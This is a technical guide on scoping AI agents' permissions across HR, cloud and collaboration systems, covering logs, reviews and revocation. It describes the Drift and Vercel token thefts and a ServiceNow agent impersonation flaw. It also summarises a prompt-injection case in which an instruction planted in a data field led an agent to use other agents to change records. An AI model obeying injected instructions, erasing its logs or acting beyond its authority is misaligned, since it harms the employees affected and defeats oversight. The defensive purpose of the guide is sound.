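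An agent can also be limited to selected sites when it acts for a user. Microsoft allows only what both the app and the user have permission to do, so Ines couldn't use the agent to open a site that is closed to her.

This approach has a weakness when an agent needs search. In a comment on a post by Microsoft (2024), Michal Kubis reported that Microsoft's search API doesn't work with `Sites.Selected` alone, and that when he added `Sites.Read.All`, the app searched every site. Permissions in Microsoft 365 add up, so a broad one makes a narrow one pointless. The agent can instead list the files on its selected sites and search those itself, which is slower but keeps its access limited to those sites.

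#### One mailbox

Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes how an administrator can grant an app a permission and specify which mailboxes it covers. An older feature, application access policies, did a similar job, but Microsoft's *Limiting application permissions to specific Exchange Online mailboxes using Application Access Policies* advises against using it for new set-ups.

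The mailbox limit doesn't narrow permissions that the app holds in Entra. If *M₁* is the set of mailboxes that an Entra permission covers and *M₂* the set chosen in Exchange, the app can open:

*M = M₁ ∪ M₂*

If the company chooses the helpdesk mailbox in Exchange but leaves `Mail.Read` in Entra, *M₁* contains all 401 mailboxes and so does *M*. In *Scoping application Crestron to access only room mailboxes of resourcetype Workspace*, PoorMens_Bravo (2025) asked how to limit an app to certain meeting-room mailboxes. Another forum user replied that the app would bypass the limit unless the administrator removed such permissions from Entra. The company should therefore test the limit by having the agent request a mailbox it shouldn't be able to open.

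#### One team

Microsoft also offers resource-specific consent, which gives an app permissions in a single team. Everyone in a Microsoft Teams team can use its standard channels and their files, so adding Marta to the payments team would give her access to both.

The company should check that the single-team permissions include adding members. If they don't, the company can add members through a small program like the one for GitHub teams. The program would need its own ordinary app registration, because Entra doesn't let agent identities hold the permission to change any group's membership.

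### Atlassian: service accounts and scopes

Atlassian makes Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, where teams write shared pages. Suppose the onboarding agent also opens a Jira task for the IT team to prepare Marta's laptop. An organisation administrator can create a service account for the agent and give it a token.

According to Atlassian's *Manage API tokens for service accounts*, an administrator can choose scopes for reading, writing and deleting content, such as `read:jira-work` and `write:jira-work`. Atlassian's *Create OAuth 2.0 credential for service accounts* describes another scoped credential, which a program exchanges for access tokens.

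The `write:jira-work` scope isn't limited to a particular project, so that limit has to come from the service account's own permissions. The agent can do only what both the scope and the account allow. Atlassian may add a new service account to its default access groups, as it does a new employee, and the account could then see every project open to all staff. An administrator should remove it from those groups and give it access only to the IT team's equipment project.

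Service accounts can't use Atlassian's older tokens, which have no scopes. Atlassian's *401 Unauthorized error when service account accesses Jira or Confluence API* notes that some third-party integrations work only with those older tokens. An administrator who sees the 401 error might substitute a token from their own account, which would undo the separation between that account and the agent's. Atlassian recommends asking the vendor whether it supports scoped tokens.

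Companies that run Jira on their own servers have fewer choices. Atlassian's *How service accounts work in Data Center* lists only two scopes for Jira service accounts, READ and WRITE, and WRITE includes READ. These accounts can't use functions that require an administrator, so even a carelessly granted scope won't give an agent administrator powers in Jira.

### The onboarding agent's grants

Suppose the company uses either Slack with Google Workspace or Microsoft 365, and its identity provider has already created Marta's account. The agent then doesn't need permission to create users.

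| Need | Slack and Google Workspace | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Find Marta | `users:read` and `users:read.email` in Slack | Permission to read user profiles |
| Invite her to the set channels | `channels:write.invites` and `groups:write.invites`, with the bot in those channels only | Permission to add members to the payments team only |
| Share the folder | Service account as an editor of that folder | Selected access to that folder, at a level that allows sharing |
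| Private messages | No scope for reading messages | No permission to read chats or channel messages |
| Mailboxes | No Gmail scope and no domain-wide delegation | No mail permission in Entra |

In Slack, `channels:write.invites` covers invitations to public channels and `groups:write.invites` covers invitations to private ones. If every channel on the list is public, the agent doesn't need `groups:write.invites`. The scopes for finding Marta cover the whole staff directory, so the agent can still read everyone's entry, including email addresses.

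If the agent later has to answer newcomers' questions by email, it can have its own mailbox. On Microsoft 365, an administrator would grant access to that mailbox in Exchange and still grant no mail permissions in Entra.

### The Drift token theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that let Drift use those companies' accounts in other products, including Salesforce, where companies keep customer and sales records. In August 2025, attackers used these tokens to copy data from hundreds of Drift's customers.

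According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account months earlier, from March to June 2025, and downloaded code and added a guest user. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens. According to a later summary of the investigation, the attacker used Salesloft's GitHub personal access tokens to look for secrets. Salesloft has since stopped using personal access tokens for access.

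*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the theft, reports that the attacker exported large volumes of Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August, including customer accounts, sales opportunities, user details and support cases. The attacker then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens. Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

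On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens. Salesloft initially believed that customers without the Salesforce connection were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift Email to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

The chat agent's model played no part in this, and nobody had to trick it with injected text. Narrower grants couldn't have prevented the theft either, because the tokens were on Drift's side. They would have changed what the tokens could open:

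- **Mail.** Only mailboxes that a customer had connected to Drift were exposed. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found one exposed email account, and its Salesforce data was unaffected. If customers had given Drift domain-wide delegation with a mail scope, the same theft could have exposed every mailbox they had.
- **Salesforce records.** Salesloft's instructions for reconnecting Drift told administrators to log in with their Salesforce credentials. An app that a user authorizes in Salesforce works within that user's permissions, so a separate Salesforce user with access only to sales contacts would have kept support cases out of reach. A customer that used Drift to answer support questions might have needed to leave them open.
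- **Network addresses.** Drift's own traffic came from a known set of addresses, while much of the attacker's came from Tor, a network that hides a caller's location. A customer that accepted Drift's token only from the known addresses would have rejected those requests. The attacker had been inside Drift's AWS environment, though, and might have found a way to send requests from there.

The passwords and keys in support cases needed a different remedy because someone had pasted them into records that many people and programs could read. Even a correctly limited app might have had a good reason to read those records.

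### The Vercel breach

A theft in 2026 began when an employee approved an AI agent. Context AI offered a workspace where agents made presentations and spreadsheets and could act in users' other applications. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, wasn't a customer of Context AI, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026).

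In March 2026, Context AI found an intruder in its AWS environment. In April it learned that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel (2026) also traces the incident to Context AI, and reports that the attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then reached an internal environment. There the attacker decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords and keys. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

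Context AI adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access. Context AI has an interest in sharing the blame, but its explanation fits Google's default, which lets employees approve any third-party app. Google also has a setting that lets employees sign in to unreviewed apps while sharing only their name, email address and profile picture. With that setting, the employee could still have tried the product, but the stolen token would not have given access to files or mail.

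A narrower scope might not have stopped the attacker. Neither company's statement explains how the attacker used a token to take control of the employee's account. A token limited to selected files would have kept the attacker from reading a password-reset message in the employee's mail, but not from reading a password in a document the employee had chosen to share with the agent.

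## Workday and other HR systems: limits by field, employee group and process

Every record in an HR system mixes facts that colleagues may know with facts they shouldn't. Marta's record contains her department and her manager, but also her salary, her bank account and any sick leave she takes. An agent that uses such records needs three limits at once:

- which fields it can use, for example name but not salary;
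- which employees it covers, for example one country instead of the whole company;
- which steps of a process it can take, for example proposing a change but not approving it.

Suppose the HR system stores 60 fields about each person, and covers 400 employees and five people who have signed a contract but haven't started. The onboarding agent needs five of those fields: the four it reads, and a new one where it records that a newcomer's accounts are ready. If each field of each person counts as one item, the limits work out like this:

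| Limits on the agent | Items within its reach |
|---|---|
| None | 60 × 405 = 24,300 |
| Five fields, everyone | 5 × 405 = 2,025 |
| Every field, future starters | 60 × 5 = 300 |
| Five fields, future starters | 5 × 5 = 25 |

An agent limited only in which fields it can read could still copy the whole staff list, and one limited only to five employees could still read their bank details. Limits on process steps matter once an agent can make changes that affect people's pay or employment.

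### The onboarding agent's grant

| Field | The agent may | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Read it | Future starters |
| Start date | Read it | Future starters |
| Department | Read it | Future starters |
| Manager | Read it | Future starters |
| Account status | Change it from "pending" to "ready" | Future starters |

The agent can't start or approve any HR process, and it loses access to Marta's record on her first day. The company should identify future starters by their start date rather than by a "new hire" label. Otherwise a faulty import could also give the agent access to existing employees' records.

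An HR administrator's account has none of these limits. In Workday, a widely used HR and finance system, groups such as HR Administrator and Payroll Administrator don't restrict which employees their members can see, according to Workday's *Security Group Configuration and Constraints*. In the manual's example, an employee can run a pay and benefits report only for himself, his manager can also run it for the manager's team, and a compensation administrator can run it for any worker. Members who change jobs stay in these groups until someone removes them, so a long-serving administrator may still have access from several earlier roles.

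If the onboarding agent used such an account, it would have access to every employee's salary, bank details and leave records. A leak of any diagnoses in the leave records would be permanent, while employees could respond to leaked bank details by opening new accounts.

### An integration user in Workday

An integration is a program that connects Workday to another system. Workday advises against running one under an employee's account, because employees leave and change jobs. It recommends a separate integration system user for each integration, and Microsoft's *Integrate Workday with your Employee Self-Service deployment* has customers create one for Microsoft's HR agent. The set-up goes like this:

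1. An administrator creates the integration system user. The setting "Do Not Allow UI Sessions" prevents interactive login, as SureCloud explains in instructions for its own product. A thief with the password then can't browse records on Workday's website, although programs can still use the account.
2. The administrator creates a security group for that user. Only integration system users can belong to such a group.
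3. The administrator adds the group to the security policies of the domains it needs. A domain is a container for related tasks, reports, fields and web services. "Get" lets the integration read them, and "Put" lets it change them.
4. If the integration takes part in a business process, such as a hire, the administrator adds the group to that process's policy. The policy has separate permissions for starting, approving, cancelling and other steps.
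5. The administrator assigns the user to the integration and tests it.

Workday suggests checking that the integration gets the same data as it did under the employee's account. The company should also check that unauthorized requests fail, for example by having the integration request a salary it isn't allowed to see.

A domain can cover more than its name suggests. Workday's domain for employees' beneficiaries has 29 items of its own, but its security policy covers 71 actions and 39 reporting items because it also governs the policies beneath it. An administrator who wants to grant access to only four fields therefore has to read the list of what each policy covers.

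#### Constrained and unconstrained groups

The security group's type determines which employees the integration can access. An unconstrained group covers all of them. According to SailPoint's *Creation of the Integration Security Group*, a constrained group covers only the organisations an administrator selects, which must all be of the same type, such as cost centres.

Workday says that most integrations use unconstrained groups. Ping Identity, which sells login software, requires one for its Workday connection and asks for read-only access to employment status and to home and work contact details. The connection can therefore read the home address of everyone in the company. Software that manages logins for all employees may need to cover everyone, but it probably doesn't need their home addresses. An agent that deals with one new employee a week doesn't need company-wide access or home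 addresses.

A constrained group suits a limit based on an organisation, such as "employees in the Lisbon office". "People who haven't started yet" usually isn't an organisation, so the onboarding agent's company needs to apply that limit another way. It can use a small program, like the one for GitHub teams, that holds the Workday credential, checks start dates and returns only the four fields. The agent can write to Workday only by asking the program to mark a newcomer's accounts as ready.

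### Registering an agent with Workday

Workday also has accounts made for agents, which it calls agent system users. Companies manage them in the Agent System of Record, a registry for agents built by Workday, its partners or the customer. An agent's entry lists its skills, meaning the tasks it can do, and the Workday APIs that each skill may use. For an agent that the company built itself, registration has these steps:

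1. An administrator sends the agent's definition to Workday through an API, which is the only way to register an outside agent, according to Workday's *Register External Agents*.
2. The administrator chooses which skills to enable and which employees may use them.
3. The administrator activates the agent, and Workday enables its account.
4. If the agent works on its own authority, Workday creates a security group for it. The administrator adds this group to the domain and process policies that the agent needs, as Workday's *Configure Security Policies for Agent Skills* describes.

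Each skill works in one of two modes. In ambient mode, the agent uses its own permissions and acts on a schedule or in response to an event. In delegate mode, it acts for a user. Workday's *Agent Security* describes a version of the overlap rule for this second mode. Workday checks whether the user belongs to a group that may use the skill, then whether the user's permissions cover the request, down to individual fields. If the company offers a skill to all employees but the skill's API is open only to managers, an employee who isn't a manager can talk to the agent, but the request fails. The log records the agent as the actor and the user as the person it acted for.

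An outside agent's access token in delegate mode lasts four hours, and customers can't yet shorten this. Workday's *FAQ* adds that Workday can't detect stolen credentials for its customers. If a customer suspects a theft, it has to disable the agent's login itself.

For the onboarding agent's scheduled runs, the small program with an integration user is the better choice. Workday's instructions for an ambient agent's group explain how to choose domains and access levels but describe no way to limit the group to certain employees. The registry is useful if managers also ask the agent for things in Workday, because delegate mode applies each manager's own limits. However, Workday notes that some of its own agents, including those for its recruiting product HiredScore, aren't in the registry.

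### SAP SuccessFactors: roles and target populations

In SuccessFactors, SAP's HR system, an administrator who grants a permission also specifies which employees it covers. SAP's *Configuring Role-Based Permissions* describes permission roles, which contain permissions such as editing a job title or resetting passwords. The administrator assigns a role to a granted population, the users who receive the permissions, and links it to a target population, the employees whose records those users can access.

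The granted population would contain only the onboarding agent's account. The role would let the agent view four fields and edit one, and the target population would be future starters. To split the work between offices, the company could give a Lisbon agent and a Berlin agent the same role with different target populations.

Some permissions can't be limited to a target population. SAP marks the ones that need a target population, and its examples include managing pay scales and managing workflows. The administrator should therefore check whether each permission in the agent's role supports one.

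SAP explains this model on its public training pages, but only customers who log in can read some of its detailed support articles. Workday publishes more of its administrator's guide, although it also sends readers to a customer community for some topics. A company still choosing an HR system should ask the vendor to demonstrate all three limits with a test account.

### A bank-detail change that needs two identities

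Suppose a company's payroll agent handles employees' requests. It receives a message from the email account of an employee, Marta, saying that she has changed banks and giving a new account number. The message may be from Marta, or from a criminal who has broken into her mailbox to steal her salary.

1. The agent reads the message and starts a bank-detail change with the new number.
2. The HR system holds the change and sends it to a payroll officer.
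3. The officer calls Marta on the phone number already in her record, not one from the message.
4. If Marta confirms the change, the officer approves it and the HR system updates her record.

| Permission | Payroll agent | Payroll officer |
|---|---|---|
| Start a bank-detail change | Yes | No |
| Approve it | No | Yes |
| Edit bank details outside the process | No | No |

Banks, accountants and payroll departments call this separation of duties, and they used it long before AI agents existed. If one identity could both propose and approve the change, a criminal would only have to deceive the agent. With two, the criminal also has to deceive the officer. If the agent accepts one in ten fraudulent requests and the officer misses one in ten of those, one in a hundred succeeds:

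*0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01*

This calculation assumes that the agent and the officer make their mistakes independently. An officer who reads only the agent's summary and clicks "approve" will probably repeat the agent's mistake. The phone call matters because it gives the officer evidence that didn't come from the criminal. As with pull requests on GitHub, the approver should be a person, not another agent.

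In Workday, the company would allow the agent's group to start this process but not to approve it. Three other permissions could undo the division:

- **Direct editing.** If the agent's group can also change the domain that contains bank details, the agent may be able to skip the process.
- **Approval for a user.** If the agent has a skill for approving changes in delegate mode, the officer could tell it to approve its own proposal. The log would name the officer, but the agent would have done both steps. The agent should have no approval skill, whoever asks.
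- **Group membership.** An agent that can add users to security groups could add an accomplice to the approvers. Workday can send such changes to another administrator for review, including when an administrator requests more access for themselves.

The officer's work grows with the number of requests. In a company of 400 people, bank-detail changes are rare enough that a phone call for each is reasonable. A new desk number doesn't need the same check.

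### When an agent accepts a false user

Permission checks are useful only if the system knows who the user is. ServiceNow sells a platform on which employees send requests to IT, HR and other departments, and its AI agents can carry out some of those requests. In January 2026, AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* described a flaw that let an outsider with no account impersonate any user by supplying that person's email address, without a password or second login factor.

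The agents then worked with the impersonated user's permissions. AppOmni, a security company, showed that an attacker posing as an administrator could get an agent to create an account with full administrator rights. That account would have kept working after the conversation ended.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later for most of the customers it hosts. Customers who run the software themselves had to install an update. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*.

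An ordinary login flaw allowed the impersonation, and no limit on an agent could have prevented it, but the agent made the flaw much more serious. AppOmni found that impersonation alone let an attacker do little beyond sending misleading messages to support staff. The demonstration relied on an example agent that could create records in any table, which ServiceNow has since removed. Under the overlap rule, impersonating an administrator makes the user's permissions (*U*) very large, but the agent's own permissions (*A*) still apply. If the only available agent had been one that could look up leave balances, the attacker would have seen private data but couldn't have created an administrator.

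CyberScoop also describes earlier AppOmni research on ServiceNow, in which the users were genuine. A user with few permissions put instructions in a data field, and an agent working for a user with more permissions later read them. That agent used other agents to change records it couldn't change alone. By default, ServiceNow grouped agents into teams whose members could find one another, and its protection against prompt injection didn't stop the attack. ServiceNow said the design was intentional, and it clarified its documentation.

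Companies can reduce this risk by putting agents with different jobs in separate teams. An agent that reads free text from HR forms, for example, shouldn't be able to call one that changes pay.

### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 25 May 2018 and doesn't exempt AI agents. An employer may use only the personal data that a specific purpose requires. Article 25 extends this to how accessible the data is by default, so the law covers the records an agent can open as well as those it does open. An employer would struggle to justify an onboarding agent that can open every salary record, even if it never does. Article 9 sets stricter rules for health data, such as the reason for sick leave.

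The EU's AI Act adds duties for some HR systems. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two articles, which cover testing AI systems for bias and developing them in supervised test environments, so neither gives an agent in daily use more access to employee records.

The EU AI Act doesn't define AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the legal duties that apply to an agent depend on its field, its actions and whose rights they affect. The paper classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, and notes that GDPR Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, may also apply. It also identifies a need to limit an agent's privileges outside the model. An employer can set such limits with a Workday security policy, but not with an instruction in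 the agent's prompt.

The act's list of high-risk uses, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, covers recruitment and also systems that:

- make decisions affecting terms of work, promotion or dismissal;
- allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits;
- monitor and evaluate people's performance at work.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in employment were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date. Most of the act's other rules have applied since August.

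The onboarding agent probably isn't high-risk, because it starts work after the company has hired someone and gives everyone in a department the same accounts. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, routine tools with little effect on workers can fall outside the high-risk category. But the act's exemption for lower-risk uses doesn't cover a listed system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate them. If the company later had the agent assess newcomers' performance in their sandboxes, it would need to classify the agent again.

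Employers may also have to inform or consult workers before introducing an agent, whether or not it is high-risk. Existing EU and national duties to do so still apply to AI systems, according to *Recital 92*, an explanatory passage in the act reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

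## Owners, logs, reviews and shutdown

Suppose the company has given the onboarding agent an AWS role, a GitHub App, a Slack bot, a Google service account and a Workday integration user. Different administrators created these identities, and most will keep working until someone switches them off, even if the company has stopped using the agent.

Bradshaw illustrates the risks of neglect with an invented incident. A team in a hurry gives a purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders beyond its authority, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The agent has no named sponsor, and investigators have to reconstruct events from chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs.

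### From request to removal

Companies already manage employees' accounts from hiring to departure. An agent's identities can go through similar steps:

1. Clara Novak, who runs HR operations, requests the onboarding agent. She describes its task, what starts a run and what it needs in each system.
2. Clara becomes its sponsor, the person who answers for what the agent does and decides whether the company still needs it.
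3. The security team compares the permissions with the task and approves them.
4. The agent works, and each system logs its actions.
5. Clara and the security team review the agent at set intervals and whenever its tools change.
6. The approval expires after a year unless Clara renews it.
7. When the company no longer needs the agent, administrators remove its identities and permissions.

The agent needs a sponsor because someone has to decide whether an odd action was a mistake, tell the people it affected and stop the agent if necessary. If a whole team has this job, each member may assume a colleague is doing it.

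The sponsor needn't be a technician. Clara knows whether a new hire should have received a sandbox, but the agent's developer may not. The company should separately record the developer as the person who maintains the software and its credentials. Clara doesn't need permission to change those credentials, and her account is less useful to an attacker without it.

An inventory lists each agent with its sponsor, task, tools, identities, last review and expiry date. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes stages of control by what a company could find out during an incident. A company with no inventory could find out nothing. One that has only listed its identities knows which credentials exist, but not who owns them or what they can reach. A company that has matched each identity to an owner, a purpose and its actual permissions knows that too, but still can't tell whether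 the agent exceeded its purpose.

On AWS, a company can tag every role meant for agents, for example with `Usage: Agent`. AWS suggests using the tag to list agent roles across all accounts and find those without a permission boundary. This search misses untagged roles and identities outside AWS, such as a GitHub App or Slack bot, so the inventory has to list the agent's identity in every system.

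### When the sponsor leaves

If Clara resigns, the onboarding agent keeps running, because none of its credentials depend on her account. No error message alerts anyone that the agent has lost its sponsor.

The company can use the HR system's record of Clara's departure to start a handover. Her deputy takes over immediately, and a permanent sponsor has to accept the agent within, say, 14 days. If nobody does, the company suspends the agent. Suspension is better than deletion at this point because a new sponsor may still come forward, and redeploying a deleted agent may require granting all its permissions again.

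Some companies may prefer to transfer the agent automatically to Clara's manager. The inventory will then list a sponsor, but the manager may not know what the agent does or have agreed to be responsible for it. The new sponsor should review the agent's task and permissions before accepting.

When a user leaves, the company should revoke any token that lets an agent act for them, including refresh tokens stored in a vault. Google Cloud's credential vault shows which users agents can act for and lets the company revoke that access.

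### Reading one CloudTrail record

CloudTrail is the AWS service that logs API calls. AWS has published a sample record of an agent that read a stored file with a developer's role, through one of AWS's managed MCP servers. These are its fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `eventVersion` | `1.11` | Format of the record |
| `type` | `AssumedRole` | The caller used temporary credentials for a role |
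| `principalId` | `AROAEXAMPLE:developer-session` | The role's internal ID and the session's name |
| `arn` | Ends in `DeveloperRole/developer-session` | The role and session again, in readable form |
| `accountId` | `111122223333` | The AWS account |
| `sessionIssuer` | `DeveloperRole` | The role behind the session |
| `invokedBy` | `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` | The call came through the AWS MCP Server |
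| `eventSource` and `eventName` | `s3.amazonaws.com` and `GetObject` | Someone read a file in AWS storage |
| `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent` | `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` in both | The MCP server again |
| `eventType` | `AwsApiCall` | An API call |
| `managementEvent` and `eventCategory` | `false` and `Data` | A data event |

`invokedBy` is the most useful field here because it distinguishes this call from one the developer made directly. But the role and session have generic names, so if several developers use both, the record doesn't identify the developer. The MCP server's name has also replaced the network address and the program's name, which would normally help, so an investigator can't see which computer or coding assistant the request came from.

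The last line of the table can affect whether the record exists. When one of AWS's managed MCP servers passes on a call, AWS classifies that call as a data event, which CloudTrail captures only if the company has turned on data event logging. A company should test this by having an agent read a harmless file and then looking for the record.

If the assistant runs the same command from a shell, the record has no marker and looks the same as a record of the developer's own work.

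### The same log with the agent's own role

When the onboarding agent creates Marta's sandbox with its own role, the central part of the record might look like this:

```json
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/onboarding-agent/run-2041"
  },
  "eventSource": "cloudformation.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "CreateStack"
}
```

The role now identifies the agent, whether or not the request came through an MCP server. The session name identifies the run if the software generates a new one for each run. One of AWS's code samples uses the fixed name `mcp-server-session`, which would give every run the same label.

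The software can also attach tags when it takes on the role. These tags appear in the log entry for that step, and an investigator can use the session name to connect them with later calls. If Jonas asks for a sandbox, the software could add the tag `RequestedBy: jonas.weber`. An attacker who controls the software could enter a different name in the tag.

| An investigator's question | Developer's role, managed MCP server | Agent's own role |
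|---|---|---|
| Did an agent do this? | Yes if the marker is present, unclear if it is missing | Yes, if only the agent can take on the role |
| Which agent was it? | Not shown | The onboarding agent |
| Which run was it? | Not shown | `run-2041` |
| Who asked for it? | Perhaps the developer, if the session name identifies one | Only shown if the software adds a tag |
| What else could it have changed? | Anything the developer's role allows | Anything the agent's role allows |
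| Why did the model choose it? | Not shown | Not shown |

The developer's role can have one advantage, which is that an investigator immediately knows whom to ask if the session is named after a person. For the onboarding agent, the investigator would look up its sponsor in the inventory.

Neither record shows what led to the model's choice, so the agent's own software has to log what started the run, what text the model received, which tool it called and which version of the model it used. If that log includes `run-2041`, the investigator can match it with CloudTrail. The agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete the log, since injected instructions could lead it to erase the evidence. The log also needs access limits because it may contain personal data from HR forms.

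A separate role also makes alarms more useful. AWS recommends alarms for sensitive operations, such as deletions and changes to permissions. On a developer's role, an alarm for every deletion would go off during normal work. The onboarding agent never needs to delete anything, so a single attempt is reason enough to call Clara.

### Why yearly reviews come too late

In an access review, someone checks whether each identity still needs its permissions. Many companies review employees' access once a year. That is often tolerable for people because their jobs don't change much from month to month and their transfers appear in the HR system.

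An agent's job can change without any such event. For example, it may need another permission after a developer connects a new tool or rewrites its instructions. AWS lists reviewing agents on the same schedule as human users as a common problem, because agents' permissions can drift much faster.

Suppose the onboarding agent's developers add one tool, with one new permission, at the start of every month:

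| When reviews happen | New permissions since the last review | Average wait for review | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of each year | 12 | 6.5 months | 12 months |
| At the end of each quarter | 3 | 2 months | 3 months |
| Before each change | 1 | None | None |

AWS recommends quarterly reviews of agent roles. This is much better than yearly reviews, but a bad permission could still last three months. The company should also review the agent before any change to its tools, model or permissions. Quarterly reviews are still necessary because they can catch changes that bypass this process, such as a colleague adding the agent's bot to another Slack channel.

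An agent's permissions often grow because developers respond to "access denied" errors by adding the missing permission so that the run can finish. AWS warns against doing this without checking whether the request fits the agent's purpose. The error may mean that the policy is too narrow, or that the agent is following an instruction hidden in an HR form.

### Finding and removing unused permissions

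To find permissions that an agent doesn't use, a company can compare what it may do with what it has done. If *G* is the set of permissions granted and *L* the set that appears in the logs over some period, the unused ones are:

*N = G ∖ L*

AWS's IAM Access Analyzer reports unused access. A company that uses its own logs to find unused permissions has to make sure the logs are complete. If it hasn't switched on data event logging, a permission that the agent uses every day to read files could appear unused.

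Some unused permissions have a purpose. AWS notes that reviewers may be unable to tell these apart from ones that nobody needs. A 90-day comparison for the onboarding agent might produce this list:

| Unused permission | Clara's explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Delete sandboxes | Left over from a trial | Remove it |
| Read the Berlin sandbox template | The Berlin office opens in March | Remove it and grant it again in March |
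| Read the list of summer interns' start dates | The agent needs it every June | Grant it for June only |

For an agent that handles one new hire a week, the company should remove any permission it doubts the agent still needs. Removing one too early would cause a refused request and perhaps delay the new hire's account, but that is easier to repair than the harm an attacker could do with an extra permission.

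Someone who knows the task also has to review the used permissions, because *L* includes any that the agent uses but should not hold.

### Stop, revoke, remove

In a planned shutdown, an administrator first stops the agent by switching off the HR event that starts runs, ending any run in progress and disabling the software. If the agent were still running when its tokens were revoked, it could request new ones.

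The next step is to revoke tokens and other credentials. Some would expire within an hour, but a GitHub App's private key has no expiry date. In September, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA completed guidelines on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

Administrators then remove the agent's permissions in every system:

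| System | Revoke | Then remove |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Open sessions, by denying the role every action | The role, and any mention of it in bucket or key policies |
| GitHub | Installation tokens and private keys | The App |
| Slack | The bot token | The app and its bot |
| Google Drive | The service account's keys and tokens | The account, and its entry in the folder's sharing list |
| Workday | The integration user's login | The user, its security group and the group's entries in policies |

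The small programs that add people to GitHub teams and read Workday records must also be removed if no other agent uses them. An administrator should then try the old credentials and confirm that each system rejects them. Marta still needs her sandbox, so it stays, but someone must take responsibility for it.

In an emergency, the company should block the identity first and then stop the software, because stopping the agent doesn't stop a thief who has copied its credential. On AWS, an explicit denial on the role also affects sessions that are already open, because AWS checks the role's policies at every request.

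SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is a standard that lets one system create, update and delete identities in others. Booth and colleagues suggest it as a possible way to revoke agents' identities across systems. It would save administrators from visiting five separate screens, but only if each product supports SCIM for the agent's type of identity.

#### What Google Cloud leaves behind

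Deleting an agent on Google Cloud doesn't complete its shutdown, because the policy entries that grant it permissions remain as inactive grants until someone deletes them by hand.

If the company hosted the onboarding agent there and then deleted it, the allow policy on the `sandboxes` folder would still list the agent's identifier. The direct risk is small, because a replacement agent gets a new identifier and can't use the old grant.

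A reviewer who sees the entries may still think the deleted agent is live, or a developer setting up its replacement may copy the whole list, including permissions the old agent never needed. To prevent this, an administrator can search every policy for the old identifier, which the inventory should contain, and remove the entries.

A leftover credential at another company is more dangerous. If the agent used an HR vendor's API key, deleting the agent on Google Cloud doesn't cancel the key at the vendor.

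### Five levels of maturity

AWS describes how companies' control over agents' identities develops in five levels:

| Level | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Shared keys, broad permissions, and no reviews or way to revoke access |
| 2. Emerging | A role for each agent and separate logs, but permissions often drift |
| 3. Defined | Central management of agents' identities, short-lived credentials, and rules that help keep agents out of people's roles |
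| 4. Proactive | A boundary on every agent role, user details in delegated requests, temporary access for risky operations, and quick alerts when policies change |
| 5. Optimized | Continuous checks against logs, automatic repairs, documented reviews that match the risk, and simulated attacks |

The onboarding agent would meet much of level 4. Automatic repairs probably aren't worth building for one agent with a short list of permissions, but a company with hundreds of agents couldn't review them all by hand.

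The levels have two gaps. They mostly describe AWS's own products, so a company could score well while its agent's GitHub key sat in an unprotected file. They also don't mention a named sponsor.

Most companies seem to be near the bottom of this scale. Otsuka and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of organisations treat agents as principals. Their figures don't measure what share of agents have their own identity, and a company that had given an identity to one agent out of 50 might say it treats agents as principals.

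Kurtz and Krawiecka write in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) that most organisations don't know what their AI systems can access or who is responsible when those systems cause harm, but they give no percentage. They also report that machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. That count includes service accounts, API tokens and automated workflows, so it doesn't measure how many agents companies run.

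### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds and documents example systems from commercial products, is planning a project on these problems. Booth and colleagues described it in a February 2026 concept paper and took comments until 2 April. They asked about least privilege, and also how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, how to keep a tamper-proof log of an agent's actions and intent, and how to trace an action back to a person's authorization.

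The paper limits the first stage to agents inside organisations, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. Possible examples are office assistants, security agents and software development agents. Agents from untrusted outside sources would come at a later stage.

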